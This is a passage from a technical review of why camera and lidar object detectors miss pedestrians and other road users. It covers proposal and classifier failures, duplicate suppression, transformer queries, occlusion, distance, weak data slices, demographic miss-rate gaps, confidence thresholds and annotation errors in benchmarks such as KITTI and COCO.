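The experiment also used three datasets with harder conditions. ExDark contains internet photographs taken in low light. iCubWorld shows objects from unusual viewpoints, because a person turned them by hand in front of a humanoid robot. The third dataset comes from a competition in which robots searched underground for objects such as helmets, ropes and fire extinguishers. The detectors for the underground images were trained on about 28,000 images that the robot team had collected for the task, and the detectors for the other datasets were trained on COCO.

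| Test images | Missed, Faster R-CNN | Missed, RetinaNet | Most common failure (share of misses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 28.8% | 32.7% | background (58.2%, 77.9%) |
| ExDark | 28.4% | 30.3% | background (54.0%, 66.9%) |
| iCubWorld | 37.5% | 48.5% | interclass (about 56%, 64%) |
| Underground | 17.2% | 16.5% | background (82.8%, 94.6%) |

On iCubWorld the detectors usually found the object but gave it the wrong class. According to the paper, this happened because COCO has too few images from such viewpoints for the classifier to learn to tell the classes apart. The choice of objects may also have contributed, since the test used only books, bottles and cups, and COCO has separate classes for similar objects such as vases and wine glasses.

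These results do not show how to identify distribution shift from the component that failed. iCubWorld and ExDark both differ from the COCO training images, but only iCubWorld produced a very different pattern of failures. The underground detectors, which were trained on data for their task, failed by classifying objects as background even more often than the COCO detectors did on COCO.

None of the four is a driving dataset, so the 77.5% and 94% may not hold for driving. The shares varied greatly between datasets and could change again on street scenes, where many pedestrians are small or partly hidden. The method of tracing misses still applies to driving.

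An older experiment on driving images also points to the classifier. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Is Faster R-CNN Doing Well for Pedestrian Detection?*, examined the two stages separately on Caltech, a set of street images filmed from a car. With 100 proposals per image, the proposal network covered over 95% of pedestrians at an IoU of 0.7. Used alone as a detector, it had a log-average miss rate of 14.9%. Adding the standard second-stage classifier raised the miss rate to 20.2%.

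Zhang and colleagues found two causes. First, the classifier read its features from a map with one cell for every 16 pixels, so a distant pedestrian was only two or three cells wide, too few to describe a person. Halving the spacing to 8 pixels reduced the miss rate to 16.2%. Second, the training data had too few difficult background examples. To collect more, the researchers trained a different classifier, built from decision trees, in six rounds, and after each round they added background regions that were easily mistaken for people. Training the standard classifier on the resulting set reduced its miss rate to 14.3%. The tree-based classifier, with finer features, reached 9.6%. Proposals were good in this experiment, but it used the benchmark's "reasonable" subset, which leaves out small and heavily hidden pedestrians, who are probably the hardest to propose.

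### When duplicate removal deletes a person

Non-maximum suppression cannot distinguish two boxes on one person from boxes on two people. For boxes 40 pixels wide and of equal height, the IoU is above 0.5 whenever their centres are less than about 13 pixels apart. If two pedestrians are that close in the image, the detector deletes the box with the lower score, even if both boxes are accurate. The algorithm above would also classify this as a classifier calibration failure, but better calibration could not fix it, because raising the second person's score above the first's would only cause the first person's box to be deleted.

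Raising the threshold lets the detector keep more pedestrians who are close together, but it also lets more duplicates through. Two of these pedestrians need to be about 22 pixels apart for the detector to keep both at a threshold of 0.3, but only about 7 pixels apart at 0.7.

*Coordinate Frame Recovery, Per Class NMS and Null Return Modelling* (2026) describes the problem in a roadside lidar detector. A single suppression threshold of 0.3 IoU for all classes deleted detections of people standing in groups. Raising the threshold to 0.7 for pedestrians alone lifted mAP from 0.0751 to 0.4295, while switching suppression off gave only 0.0376. The size of the gain is hard to accept as stated, though its direction is plausible. The detector has three classes, and if they count equally, a change to one class can raise the mean by at most 0.333, less than the reported 0.354. Pedestrian boxes 0.7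 metres wide also need centres within about 0.38 metres of each other to exceed an IoU of 0.3, so badly placed boxes probably contributed to the deletions.

Suppression runs separately for each class, so it can also leave a wrong box beside a correct one. *MicroVision* (2026), a paper on a dataset of pedestrians, cyclists and e-scooter riders, reports that YOLO11 correctly detected people pushing bicycles but sometimes added a redundant cyclist box.

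Some recent detectors do not use the procedure. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025), an overview of the YOLO family, describes how YOLO26 and YOLO27 rely on it less, but cautions that this alone does not resolve severe occlusion.

### Transformer detectors

Detection transformers, a family that began with DETR in 2020, replace anchors with queries. A query is a vector that the network turns into one box with a set of class scores, and each image usually has a few hundred. In the original design, the network learns the starting queries during training and uses the same ones for every image. A decoder then updates them in stages, typically six, using the image features and the other queries to update each query.

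Training uses one-to-one matching. For each image, an algorithm pairs every labelled object with a different query, choosing the pairing with the lowest total error in class and box. The paired queries learn to output their objects, and the rest learn to output "no object". The network therefore learns to avoid duplicates and needs no non-maximum suppression.

Many newer versions have a selection step much like the proposal step. In the fast model described in *RT-DETRv2 Explained in 8 Illustrations* (2025), the network scores 8,400 locations on its feature maps for every class and passes only the 300 with the highest scores to the decoder. A pedestrian whose locations all rank below the top 300 has no query of their own. *Dense Object Detection Based on De-homogenized Queries* (2025) also notes that the locations with the highest confidence do not always have the best boxes, and it trains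 the selection step on both confidence and box quality.

An object that has a query can still be lost through its score. Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, show that one-to-one matching leads the network to give one query per object a meaningful confidence score and to push the others close to zero. Those other queries often still have accurate boxes. If a query has probability P of being paired with a given object during training, its best total score for all object classes is

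P / (P + w(1 − P)),

where w is the reduced weight that training gives to background errors, for example 0.1. A query with an even chance of being paired should score 0.91. At a 5% chance the best score is 0.34, and at 1% it is 0.09.

Park and colleagues warn that a low pedestrian score can therefore mean two things. The low score may reflect justified uncertainty, for instance because the "person" is a picture on a billboard. Or the pedestrian may be real and the box may come from one of the suppressed queries. The output doesn't distinguish these cases. The derivation covers a single object. For several people who overlap and look alike, Park and colleagues expect scores to spread over competing queries, but they support this only with example images.

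The decoder can also weaken a detection that was good at an earlier stage. *Enhanced Training of Query-Based Object Detection via Selective Query Recollection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows a traffic light whose score fell from 0.41 at the first stage to 0.21 by the fifth. With a threshold of 0.3, the detector would have found the light at the first stage and lost it by the fifth. The paper also reports how often an earlier stage had both a better box and a higher score than a correct detection at the final stage. This happened for 51.4% of correct final detections in Deformable DETR and 28.6% in AdaMixer, both trained on COCO.

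Those rates exaggerate the problem, since more than half of the earlier predictions were only marginally better and the objects had all been found anyway. Still, using the ground truth to choose the best stage for each query would have raised Deformable DETR's average precision from 44.5 to 51.7. The paper's remedy is to train the later stages more and let them work directly on queries from earlier stages. *High-Frequency Semantics and Geometric Priors for End-to-End Detection Transformers* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapts this remedy for RT-DETR on drone images. It also restores a high-resolution feature map that RT-DETR leaves out. Without that map, RT-DETR loses detail on tiny objects before any query can use it.

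In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024) made the loss visible by training networks to rebuild the input image from the data at successive points inside DETR. In one photograph, a bicycle that DETR missed began to fade in the images rebuilt from the backbone and encoder and was gone from those rebuilt after the decoder. They checked 100 random misses by hand and saw this fading in 92.

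The late fading is unsurprising, because an image rebuilt from the final boxes and classes can hardly show an object that has no box. The early fading is more informative, because it suggests that some objects are already weakly represented before DETR applies its queries. However, Rathjens and colleagues do not report how many of the objects DETR found also faded early, so it is unclear how well early fading predicts a miss.

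Two 2026 papers compare transformers with older designs. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* made the same feature improvement to the older Mask R-CNN and the transformer RT-DETR. It mainly removed false detections on background in Mask R-CNN, while in RT-DETR it mainly recovered missed objects. It also generally raised RT-DETR's confidence scores, which moved the best threshold from 0.45 to 0.55, so comparing RT-DETR with and without the improvement at one fixed threshold would be misleading. In *MicroVision*, the transformer RF-DETR had the best overall results and did better than YOLO11 on partly hidden road users, but YOLO11 was better on small pedestrians and cyclists. Neither paper traces its misses step by step as Miller and colleagues did, and no comparable breakdown exists for transformers on driving data.

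### Lidar detectors

With lidar, an object can be lost before the network runs. *Far3Det* (2022) found that 15.6% of the labelled objects in nuScenes have no lidar points on them. About two thirds of these were hidden behind other objects. The rest were in plain view but returned no laser pulses, often because they were too far away. A detector that uses only lidar cannot find such an object in that sweep.

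A few lidar points on an object may not be enough to detect it either. *Once Detected, Never Lost* (2023) examined the vehicles that its lidar system missed completely, with no output box overlapping them. Half had fewer than 5 points and 90% had fewer than 24. The system works offline on whole recordings and missed only about 0.5% of vehicles, so the vehicles it missed are harder to detect than those missed by a detector in a moving car. *3DPillars* (2025), a two-stage detector built for speed, fails in the same way on a distant pedestrian and a distant cyclist.

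For objects with enough points, many lidar detectors have a counterpart to the proposal step. They divide the ground into cells and compute a heatmap of how likely each cell is to be the centre of an object. *Dual-Domain Homogeneous Fusion with Cross-Modal Mamba and Progressive Decoder* (2025) describes the usual selection method, which keeps a cell only if it has the highest score in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood and then turns the top-scoring remaining cells into queries. This step both proposes objects and removes duplicates, so if two people of the same class stand in adjacent cells, only one of those cells can become a query.

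Later steps can rarely make up for a missing peak. The supplement to *FocalFormer3D* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that, for detectors such as CenterPoint, final boxes generally lay less than 2 metres from their starting points on the heatmap. A pedestrian without a peak nearby is therefore likely to stay undetected. To address this, FocalFormer3D searches the heatmap in several rounds, each directed at objects that the earlier ones missed.

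Adding a camera helps only if its information reaches the heatmap. *TransFusion* (2022) first chose its queries from lidar features alone, then added image features so that queries could start on objects that are hard to see in lidar. But combining the sensors can also lose objects. *Eliminating Cross-modal Conflicts in BEV Space for LiDAR-Camera 3D Object Detection* (2024) describes objects that have a peak in one sensor's heatmap but not in the combined one, because the two sensors' features conflict. Its method recovers them by taking extra queries from each sensor's heatmap.

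Evidence is mixed on how much the regressor contributes to lidar misses. *Coordinate Frame Recovery, Per Class NMS and Null Return Modelling* reports that its roadside detector found small objects but placed them too inaccurately for their size, so the detections failed the IoU test. However, Ma and colleagues found that the lidar detector PV-RCNN made fairly small localization errors for pedestrians and cyclists, mostly from wrong dimensions. Its larger problem was false detections on background. Lidar points carry no colour, so an object shaped like a person or a cyclist is easy to mistake for one.

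## Why detectors fail on familiar road scenes

Tracing a missed pedestrian to the proposal step or the classifier shows which stage failed, but not whether a better detector could have found the person. Some images contain too little information about a pedestrian for any detector to find that person. In other cases, one network misses a pedestrian that a second network with the same design and training images detects.

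### Four sources of error

Learning theory splits a model's expected error on the training distribution into four terms. Take a single decision, such as whether a patch of the image contains a pedestrian, and let R(h) again be the probability that a model h gets it wrong on a random input. Then

R(ĥ) = R* + [R(h_F) − R*] + [R(h_n) − R(h_F)] + [R(ĥ) − R(h_n)].

R* is the lowest error that any rule could reach with the same sensor data. h_F is the network with the lowest expected error among all networks with the chosen design, and h_n is the one among them that best fits the n training images. ĥ is the network that training actually produces.

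| Term | Usual name | Road example |
|---|---|---|
| R* | irreducible error | A van hides all of a pedestrian but a few pixels of hair, which could equally be part of a bush. |
| R(h_F) − R* | approximation error | The network describes the image in cells of 16 × 16 pixels, so a distant person and the post beside them share a cell. |
| R(h_n) − R(h_F) | estimation error | The training images include only two people on crutches. |
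| R(ĥ) − R(h_n) | optimization error | The training images include many posts that look like people, but training rarely samples them and stops too early. |

Suppose R*, R(h_F), R(h_n) and R(ĥ) are 1%, 2%, 5% and 6%. Limited data then causes half of the total error, and no amount of data could bring the error below 2% without a change of design. The last term can be negative, because a network that fits its training images slightly less closely sometimes does better on new ones.

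Nobody can compute these terms for a real detector, since R* and h_F are unknown, but repeated training runs give a partial answer. In *Occlusion for Free*, Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) trained YOLOv8x, a large one-stage detector, three times on KITTI with identical settings and different random seeds. The test set had 709 labelled pedestrians, so the three runs had 2,127 chances to find one. They found 1,941 and missed 186. All three runs missed the same 27 pedestrians, which accounts for 81 of the misses. In the other 105 cases, or 56%, at least one other run found the person. The image, network design and training data were therefore good enough to detect each of those people, though this does not show that a single network could find all of them.

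### Distance

Rearranging the distance formula given earlier gives a pedestrian's height in the image as h = f · H / z. For a camera with a focal length of 700 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall is about 60 pixels tall at 20 metres and 15 pixels tall at 80 metres. If the box is 0.4 times as wide as it is tall, its area falls from about 1,400 pixels to about 90. At 80 metres the pedestrian is smaller than one 16-pixel cell. Tripling the focal length to 2,100 pixels raises the heights to 179 and 45 pixels, but requires either a narrower view or a sensor with many more pixels.

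When an object covers few pixels, more than one term of the error increases. Different objects start to look the same, which raises R*, and a coarse feature map loses details that the image still contains.

Benchmarks can hide failures to detect distant pedestrians by leaving out those who appear too small in the image. The usual minimum height of 50 pixels would exclude a 1.7-metre pedestrian beyond 24 metres for a camera with a focal length of 700 pixels, and beyond 71 metres for one with a focal length of 2,100 pixels.

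Distant objects remain hard for recent models to detect. *Foundation4D* (2026), which combines object detection with 3D reconstruction, reports an mAP for its five main classes of 52.2% within 64 metres of the car, 40.4% within 108 metres, and 11.2% between 108 and 200 metres.

### Occlusion, crowds and image edges

On KITTI, the YOLOv8x detectors trained by Onyenweaku and colleagues missed 27% of largely occluded pedestrians and 3% of fully visible ones. The occluded pedestrians were also farther away, at an average of 16.9 metres compared with 13.2. With a 700-pixel focal length, a pedestrian would appear about 70 pixels tall at the longer distance and 90 at the shorter one. That difference in size is unlikely to explain a ninefold difference in miss rate.

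Even when the detector finds an occluded pedestrian, the box it draws may be too short. Of the boxes on largely occluded pedestrians, 15% were more than 10% too short, compared with 1% for visible pedestrians. If the car estimates distance from box height, a box that is 10% too short makes the person seem 11% farther away.

The effect of occlusion is far from proportional. Feifel and colleagues collected published log-average miss rates on CityPersons for pedestrians with different visible shares:

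| Detector | At least 90% visible | 65% to 90% visible | Under 65% visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSP (2019) | 7.3% | 10.4% | 49.3% |
| BGCNet (2020) | 6.1% | 8.0% | 43.9% |
| APD (2020) | 5.8% | 8.3% | 46.6% |

Hiding up to a third of a person has little effect on these detectors' miss rate, but hiding more than that multiplies it by about five. F2DNet, from 2022, reduced the miss rate for these more heavily hidden people to 32.6%.

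In crowds, people hide one another, and duplicate removal can then delete a correct box on a second person. The edge of the image also cuts off part of a person's body, much as a parked car hides it.

### Comparing the factors

These properties tend to occur together. A distant person is also small and more likely to stand behind something, so a study of one property alone can easily blame the wrong one. Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, therefore compared 21 candidates in one experiment. Seventeen came from earlier work, including distance, occlusion, brightness, fog and lens flare. They added four of their own:

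- Boundary edge strength is how sharply the brightness changes along the person's outline. It is low for someone in a black jacket in front of a dark wall.
- Background edge strength is how much sharp detail surrounds the person.
- Contrast to background is the difference between the contrast of the person and that of the surroundings.
- Crowdedness adds up the overlaps between the person's box and everyone else's.

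The formula for the crowdedness of a box b, with area A(b), is

C(b) = Σ [min(A(b), A(b′)) / max(A(b), A(b′))] · |b ∩ b′| / A(b),

where the sum runs over all other pedestrian boxes b′. A neighbour of the same size who covers half of the box adds 0.5. A neighbour with twice the area who covers the same half adds only 0.25.

Bayzidi and colleagues trained six networks, including Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and the small, fast SSD300, on more than 200,000 synthetic samples from the German research project KI-Absicherung. They then trained five of them further on about 3,500 real samples from CityPersons. They tested only on pedestrians within 50 metres, because earlier studies had already established the effect of distance and it would have obscured the effects of other factors.

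For each factor measured on individual pedestrians, they plotted recall against the factor's value, next to a histogram of how often each value occurred. They counted a factor as performance-limiting only if recall varied with the factor's value and not with how often that value occurred, since otherwise the network might have had too few examples. In terms of the formula above, they were trying to exclude estimation error.

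Nine factors passed: occlusion, distance, box height, crowdedness, fog, road wetness, and the edge strength of the outline, the background and the whole image. Occlusion had the largest effect. The trends looked much the same for all the networks, so switching from one of these designs to another would probably not remove them.

The list depends heavily on judgement. Bayzidi and colleagues read the graphs by eye, and kept boundary edge strength even though its correlation coefficient was low. *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors* (Smajić, 2022), a thesis by the paper's second author, covers the same 21 factors and keeps 16. It ranks entropy (how varied the pixel values inside the box are), occlusion, boundary edge strength and the shape of the box as the most harmful. Bayzidi and colleagues had rejected entropy and box shape, as well as truncation by the image edge,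 which the thesis also keeps. The conclusions about occlusion and weak boundary edges are the safest, since both works kept those factors. The fog and wetness results come from synthetic images only.

Both works rejected plain contrast as an explanation, but the evidence on contrast conflicts. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) sorted street images into three contrast levels and found no consistent pattern when they averaged results over eight detectors. But all four general-purpose detectors they tested missed more adults as contrast fell. YOLOX, for example, missed 6.9% of adults at the highest level and 18.2% at the lowest.

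Detectors also miss people in some poses more often than in others, and the frequency of each pose is a poor explanation for this. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* covers about 195,000 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The detectors missed people with straight elbows more often than people with bent elbows, by 4.9 percentage points on average, even though straight elbows were three times as common. They also missed people seen from the side more often than people seen from behind, by 6.3 points, although the two views were about equally common. A side view is narrower, which may be part of the reason. The differences kept the same direction among people at least 110 pixels tall.

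### Look-alike and rare classes

Some errors come from the choice of classes. A pedestrian pushing a bicycle and a cyclist look mostly alike, and at a distance the differences may cover only a few pixels. Borji (2020) analysed more than 15 models on general images in *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors*, and found that class confusion and missed objects together reduced performance more than badly placed boxes and duplicate detections.

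Rare objects mainly raise the estimation error. If people on crutches appear in one image in 50,000, as in the earlier example, a training set of 100,000 images contains about two of them. That is too few to show what crutches look like from the side, in the rain or behind a car. Training also minimises the average loss over all objects, so two examples have almost no influence on the weights.

*Foundation4D* reports a mAP over the full range of 38.0% for the five main classes and 29.1% for all twelve. If the twelve include the five, the other seven average only about 23%. Those seven are presumably rarer, which may explain their lower average, but some may also be harder to recognise.

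### Systematic weak slices

Researchers thought of the factors above in advance, but a detector can also do badly on a combination nobody listed, such as partly hidden people in dark clothes. A slice is a subset of the data whose members share a property, and a systematic weak slice is one on which the error rate is clearly higher than average. The slice must be described without mentioning the errors. Otherwise, engineers could group all the missed pedestrians together and get the highest possible error rate without learning what the misses have in common.

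*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao et al., 2025) starts from a list of attributes that safety experts might care about, such as age group, clothing colour and blur. CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, assigns these attributes to each pedestrian. A search algorithm, SliceLine, then ranks slices, which are groups of pedestrians that share one or two attributes, by error rate and size. For the driving detector, a slice counted as weak if its error rate was at least 1.5 times the average.

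CLIP's labels are often wrong, which makes weak slices look less weak than they are. To correct for this, the researchers checked 60 labels per attribute by hand. Let e₁ be the error rate among pedestrians whom CLIP assigns to the slice and e₀ the rate among the rest, and let p₁ and p₀ be the shares of those two groups that CLIP has labelled correctly. If CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, the true error rate in the slice is

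(e₁ · p₀ − e₀ · (1 − p₁)) / (p₁ + p₀ − 1).

On BDD100K, CLIP was right for 76% of the people it labelled as wearing dark clothes and 81% of those it labelled as wearing bright ones. If the detector missed 10% of the "dark" group and 4% of the "bright" group, correcting for CLIP's labelling errors would give miss rates of 12.5% and 2%, widening the gap from 6 to 10.5 percentage points. These corrected figures are approximate because the researchers found that CLIP's mistakes and the detector's are sometimes related.

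The researchers tested a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K, which missed about 5.7% of pedestrians overall. The worst of its top five slices held 14% of the pedestrians; the detector missed 22% of those, which by these figures is more than half of all the misses. Occlusion, clothing colour and skin colour recurred in the descriptions of the weak slices. They had removed small pedestrians beforehand because size would otherwise have dominated the search.

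Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *VISLIX*, do without a list of attributes. Their tool finds slices in five steps:

1. It cuts out each missed object and false detection, along with a region twice as large around it.
2. An image model turns both cut-outs into lists of numbers, so that similar scenes get similar numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm groups errors that lie close together. Each dense group becomes a slice, and isolated errors drop out.
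4. The tool adds the correct detections that lie near each slice, and calculates the slice's precision and recall.
5. Two language models, one of which can process images, write an explanation of each error and then a summary for the slice.

They tested it on PASCAL, a set of everyday photographs, not on driving data. For a car detector, it found 13 slices, including one with motorcycles where precision was 0.12. The written explanations were not always right. One summary attributed a slice's errors to the detector mistaking towels and pillows for parts of a dog, when more likely these objects hid parts of real dogs. Users can also test their own ideas, but the samples may be tiny. One expert's "cars in snow" slice had a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27, which works out to three correct detections, five false ones and eight misses.

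Yan and colleagues also used eight weak slices to retrain a person detector. They selected the existing training images that resembled the slices and trained for one more round with extra weight on them. The mAP rose from 75.4% to between 78.5% and 78.8%, while another round on the original data reduced it to 72.7%. The gain required no new images, which suggests that the earlier training had made poor use of the data. However, they found the slices using the validation images, and if they measured the gain on the same images, it is probably overstated.

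The attribute that describes a weak slice is correlated with errors but may not cause them. People in dark clothes could be harder to detect because of the clothes, or because they appear more often in night scenes. *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (2023) addresses this for driving images with counterfactual evaluation, which estimates how the result would change if only that attribute were different. A slice can also mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Two of the car detector's slices in *VISLIX* contained cars on display with their bonnets open, and the paper describes some of those images as out-of-distribution.

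### Whom detectors miss more often

Fairness tests examine slices defined by personal characteristics. Li and colleagues ran eight detectors on 8,311 street images from CityPersons, EuroCity Persons and BDD100K, for which annotators had labelled 20,115 pedestrians as adults or children. The average miss rates were:

| Group | Missed | Comparison group | Missed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
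| Children | 43.9% | Adults | 23.8% | 20.1 |
| Women | 21.5% | Men | 20.3% | 1.2 |
| Light-skinned | 30.2% | Dark-skinned | 29.7% | 0.4 |

The detectors missed children far more often than adults, and the gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Even Cascade R-CNN, one of the two most accurate detectors in the test, missed 26.6% of children and 5.1% of adults. The other two average gaps were not significant, but at night the detectors missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men, a significant difference.

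Size probably explains part of the gap for children. A child 1.2 metres tall at 20 metres appears about as tall in the image as a 1.7-metre adult at 28 metres. Li and colleagues show that children and missed pedestrians both tend to have small boxes, but that doesn't show whether detectors miss children more often than adults whose boxes are equally tall. Children were also rare, at 591 of the 20,115. The gap remained when the researchers randomly removed up to 80% of the adults from the test, which rules out the test set's imbalance as the cause. However, detectors may still have learned from too few children.

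The small average gap for skin tone combines opposite tendencies in two groups of detectors. All four general-purpose detectors missed light-skinned pedestrians more often, by 1.4 to 3.9 points, and three of these gaps were significant. Three of the four detectors designed for pedestrians missed dark-skinned people more often, by 1.4 to 3.4 points, but none of these gaps was significant. With 789 dark-skinned and 2,724 light-skinned pedestrians, and miss rates near 60%, a gap has to reach about 4 points to be significant, so the test was too small to rule out a moderate bias in the pedestrian detectors.

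Skin colour recurred in the weak slices that Gannamaneni and colleagues found on BDD100K. This is compatible with skin colour having little effect on average, because an attribute can still matter in combination with another, such as occlusion. CLIP's errors in labelling skin colour in dark images could also have contributed to the result.

Li and colleagues used only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with little or no occlusion, so the results do not cover the hardest cases. They also used the detectors' published weights instead of training each detector on the dataset it was tested on. On BDD100K, the pedestrian detectors missed 43% to 61% of light-skinned people, while the general-purpose detectors missed 5% to 8%. A difference that large suggests distribution shift, so these miss rates do not measure performance-related error alone.

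### What the confidence threshold trades

A lower confidence threshold means fewer misses but more false detections. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* gives miss rates at four thresholds:

| Detector | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| F2DNet | 3.6% | 11.4% | 20.1% | 39.5% |
| YOLOv12-X (large) | 5.5% | 18.9% | 27.5% | 51.3% |
| YOLOv12-S (small) | 5.9% | 19.8% | 31.3% | 62.0% |

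The same threshold can be stricter for one detector than for another, because each has its own scale of scores. The table also shows only one side of the trade-off, because the study did not report false detections.

For each of their 44 detectors, Feifel and colleagues found the highest threshold at which it missed the fewest nearby pedestrians, then counted the ghost detections at that threshold. The lowest count, the 0.48 per image given earlier, came from a detector with the FPN-ResNet-50 backbone. At ten images per second, that would mean almost five ghosts every second, before any tracking software removed those that do not persist. The threshold and the number of ghosts varied greatly between training runs of the same design, so engineers have to set the threshold separately for each trained network.

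The best threshold depends on what each error costs. Suppose a box has probability p of containing a real pedestrian, a miss costs C_miss, and a false detection costs C_false. Keeping the box has the lower expected cost if

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false detection, the confidence threshold should be 0.05, and if it is 99 times as harmful, the threshold should be 0.01. These thresholds are right only if the confidence score is an accurate probability.

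A single confidence threshold also leads to more misses among partly hidden people, who tend to get lower scores. With YOLOv12-S at a threshold of 0.25, the miss rate was 32.7 percentage points higher for pedestrians whose left ankle was hidden. At 0.5, the difference was 39.1 points.

### Larger models and web-scale pretraining

Detectors have improved greatly on general photographs. In 2020, Borji put the best model's average precision on COCO at 46.9% and estimated the upper limit at 78.2%. By 2023, a detection transformer called Co-DETR had reached 66.0%, closing about 60% of the gap. Larger networks, more pretraining data and better designs probably all contributed, but these scores do not show how much each one did.

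Detectors have little left to gain on some benchmarks. In *Label Convergence*, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2024) estimate that contradictory annotations limit any model to an mAP between 62.6% and 67.5% on LVIS, another large set of everyday photographs. The best models were already at the upper end of that range. The researchers conclude that current networks have enough capacity for present detection problems, so approximation error is no longer the main obstacle. The long-range results in *Foundation4D* suggest that this is not yet true for distant road users.

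Pretraining on web data has not made recognition reliable in street scenes. When CLIP labelled a pedestrian as young, it was right 69% of the time on BDD100K, 56% on Cityscapes and 42% on a set of railway scenes, even with small pedestrians excluded. *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (2025) tested small models that answer questions about images, such as Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They sometimes missed a pedestrian or another object within 20 metres that any human would see at a glance. This result does not carry over to the much larger models available in late 2026.

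The two YOLOv12 models in the table above differ in size, but both were trained on COCO without extra pedestrian data. At a threshold of 0.75, the larger model's miss rate was 10.7 points lower. With no threshold, the difference was only 0.4 points. The larger model mostly gave higher scores to people the smaller one also found. It handled occlusion no better. At a threshold of 0.25, the gap for a hidden left ankle was 32.9 points for the larger model and 32.7 for the smaller one.

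Training on more relevant data reduced the gap, but using a larger model did not. After 25 rounds of further training on CityPersons, the small model's gap for a hidden ankle fell to 20.9 points. Part of that improvement may come from how annotators draw boxes. COCO's boxes generally cover only the visible part of a person, while CityPersons boxes cover the whole body. If a car hides more than half of someone, even a perfect box around the visible part has an IoU below 0.5 with the full-body box, so the person counts as missed.

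## Recorded errors that are faults in the labels

Evaluators treat the ground truth as correct, so an annotator's mistake can end up in the results as a detector's mistake. The effect depends on what the annotator got wrong:

| Fault in the labels | What a correct detector returns | What the evaluator records |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian has no label | a box on the pedestrian | a false detection |
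| The label is 15 pixels to one side of a pedestrian 40 pixels wide | a well-placed box | a missed pedestrian and a false detection |
| A cyclist has the label "pedestrian" | a cyclist box | a missed pedestrian and a false cyclist |
| A lamp post has the label "pedestrian" | nothing | a missed pedestrian |

Missing labels can also hide real errors. If the annotator and the detector both overlook a pedestrian, the evaluator has neither a label nor a predicted box for that pedestrian, so it records no error.

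Suppose a test set contains 100 pedestrians and the annotators labelled 80 of them. The detector finds 75 of those 80 and 10 of the other 20, and draws no other boxes.

| | Measured against the labels | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians | 5 | 15 |
| False detections | 10 | 0 |
| Recall | 94% | 85% |
| Precision | 88% | 100% |

Both columns contain 15 errors, but they share only five. In the test results, the detector appears prone to detecting people who aren't there, but its only real fault is that it fails to detect some people.

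### Label faults among confident errors

Bolya and colleagues inspected the 100 most confident errors of each type that Mask R-CNN made on COCO. They attributed 30 of the localization errors and 50 of the background errors to the annotations. The breakdown in their appendix gives slightly higher totals:

| Error type | Crowd not flagged | Wrong or missing label | Ambiguous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
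| Localization | 22 | 8 | 2 | 32 |
| Background | 3 | 34 | 20 | 57 |
| Classification and localization | 1 | 36 | 29 | 66 |
| Classification | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Missed (random sample) | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |

The crowd column comes from a COCO rule that lets annotators label a few people in a crowd and draw one box around the rest, flagged as a crowd. The evaluation ignores detections inside that box. If annotators forget the flag, the evaluation treats the box as one very large person and can count correct detections of the people inside as localization errors.

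These shares don't apply to all of a detector's errors. One would expect to find forgotten objects among the confident boxes with no matching label, while a box with a score of 0.05 is more likely to be the detector's own mistake. But confident errors lower average precision the most.

The same faults occur in COCO's training images. Detectors with quite different designs sometimes draw one box around two or more objects, and Bolya and colleagues suggest that the detectors may have learned this from bad training labels. If so, these are real detection errors caused by faulty labels.

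### The 2026 recount

A much larger check followed in September 2026, in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026). The researchers paid for 5,000 hours of crowd work to recheck the labels of KITTI, Cityscapes, COCO and Pascal VOC. For KITTI, they relabelled the whole labelled set in four steps:

1. Three annotators in turn marked every object of a given class with a point. Each saw the earlier points and added any that were missing.
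2. One annotator drew a tight box round each marked object, and another checked it.
3. At least 11 annotators voted on the class. They could also answer "can't solve".
4. Unclear objects received further votes, and experts merged duplicate boxes.

The votes form a soft label, which gives each class a probability instead of naming a single class. If eight of 11 annotators choose "pedestrian" and three choose "cyclist", the soft label is 0.73 pedestrian and 0.27 cyclist. To compare the new labels with the old ones, the researchers kept only objects for which one class had more than half the votes.

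The annotators saw a suggested class when they voted, which could have swayed them. On a sample of objects shown without the suggestion, support for that class was 6 points lower on Cityscapes but 2 points higher on KITTI. The researchers adjusted the votes to reduce this bias.

KITTI's training split has 5,984 images and 31,589 original labels. The original labels had 17,371 missing boxes, 5,533 misaligned boxes and 829 boxes with the wrong class when compared with the new labels. A new box counted as missing from the original labels if no original box overlapped it with an IoU above 0.1, and an original box counted as misaligned if the best IoU was between 0.1 and 0.5. A box counted as having the wrong class only if the original and new boxes overlapped with an IoU above 0.7.

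The figure for missing boxes needs care. KITTI's original annotators marked some areas as "don't care", meaning that these contain objects they had deliberately left unlabelled. The recount includes those areas, along with objects only a few pixels tall. Stricter rules give very different numbers:

| Objects counted | Missing | Misaligned | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17,371 | 5,533 | 829 |
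| Outside "don't care" areas | 4,933 | 5,161 | 826 |
| Outside, at least 25 pixels tall | 1,441 | 3,509 | 777 |
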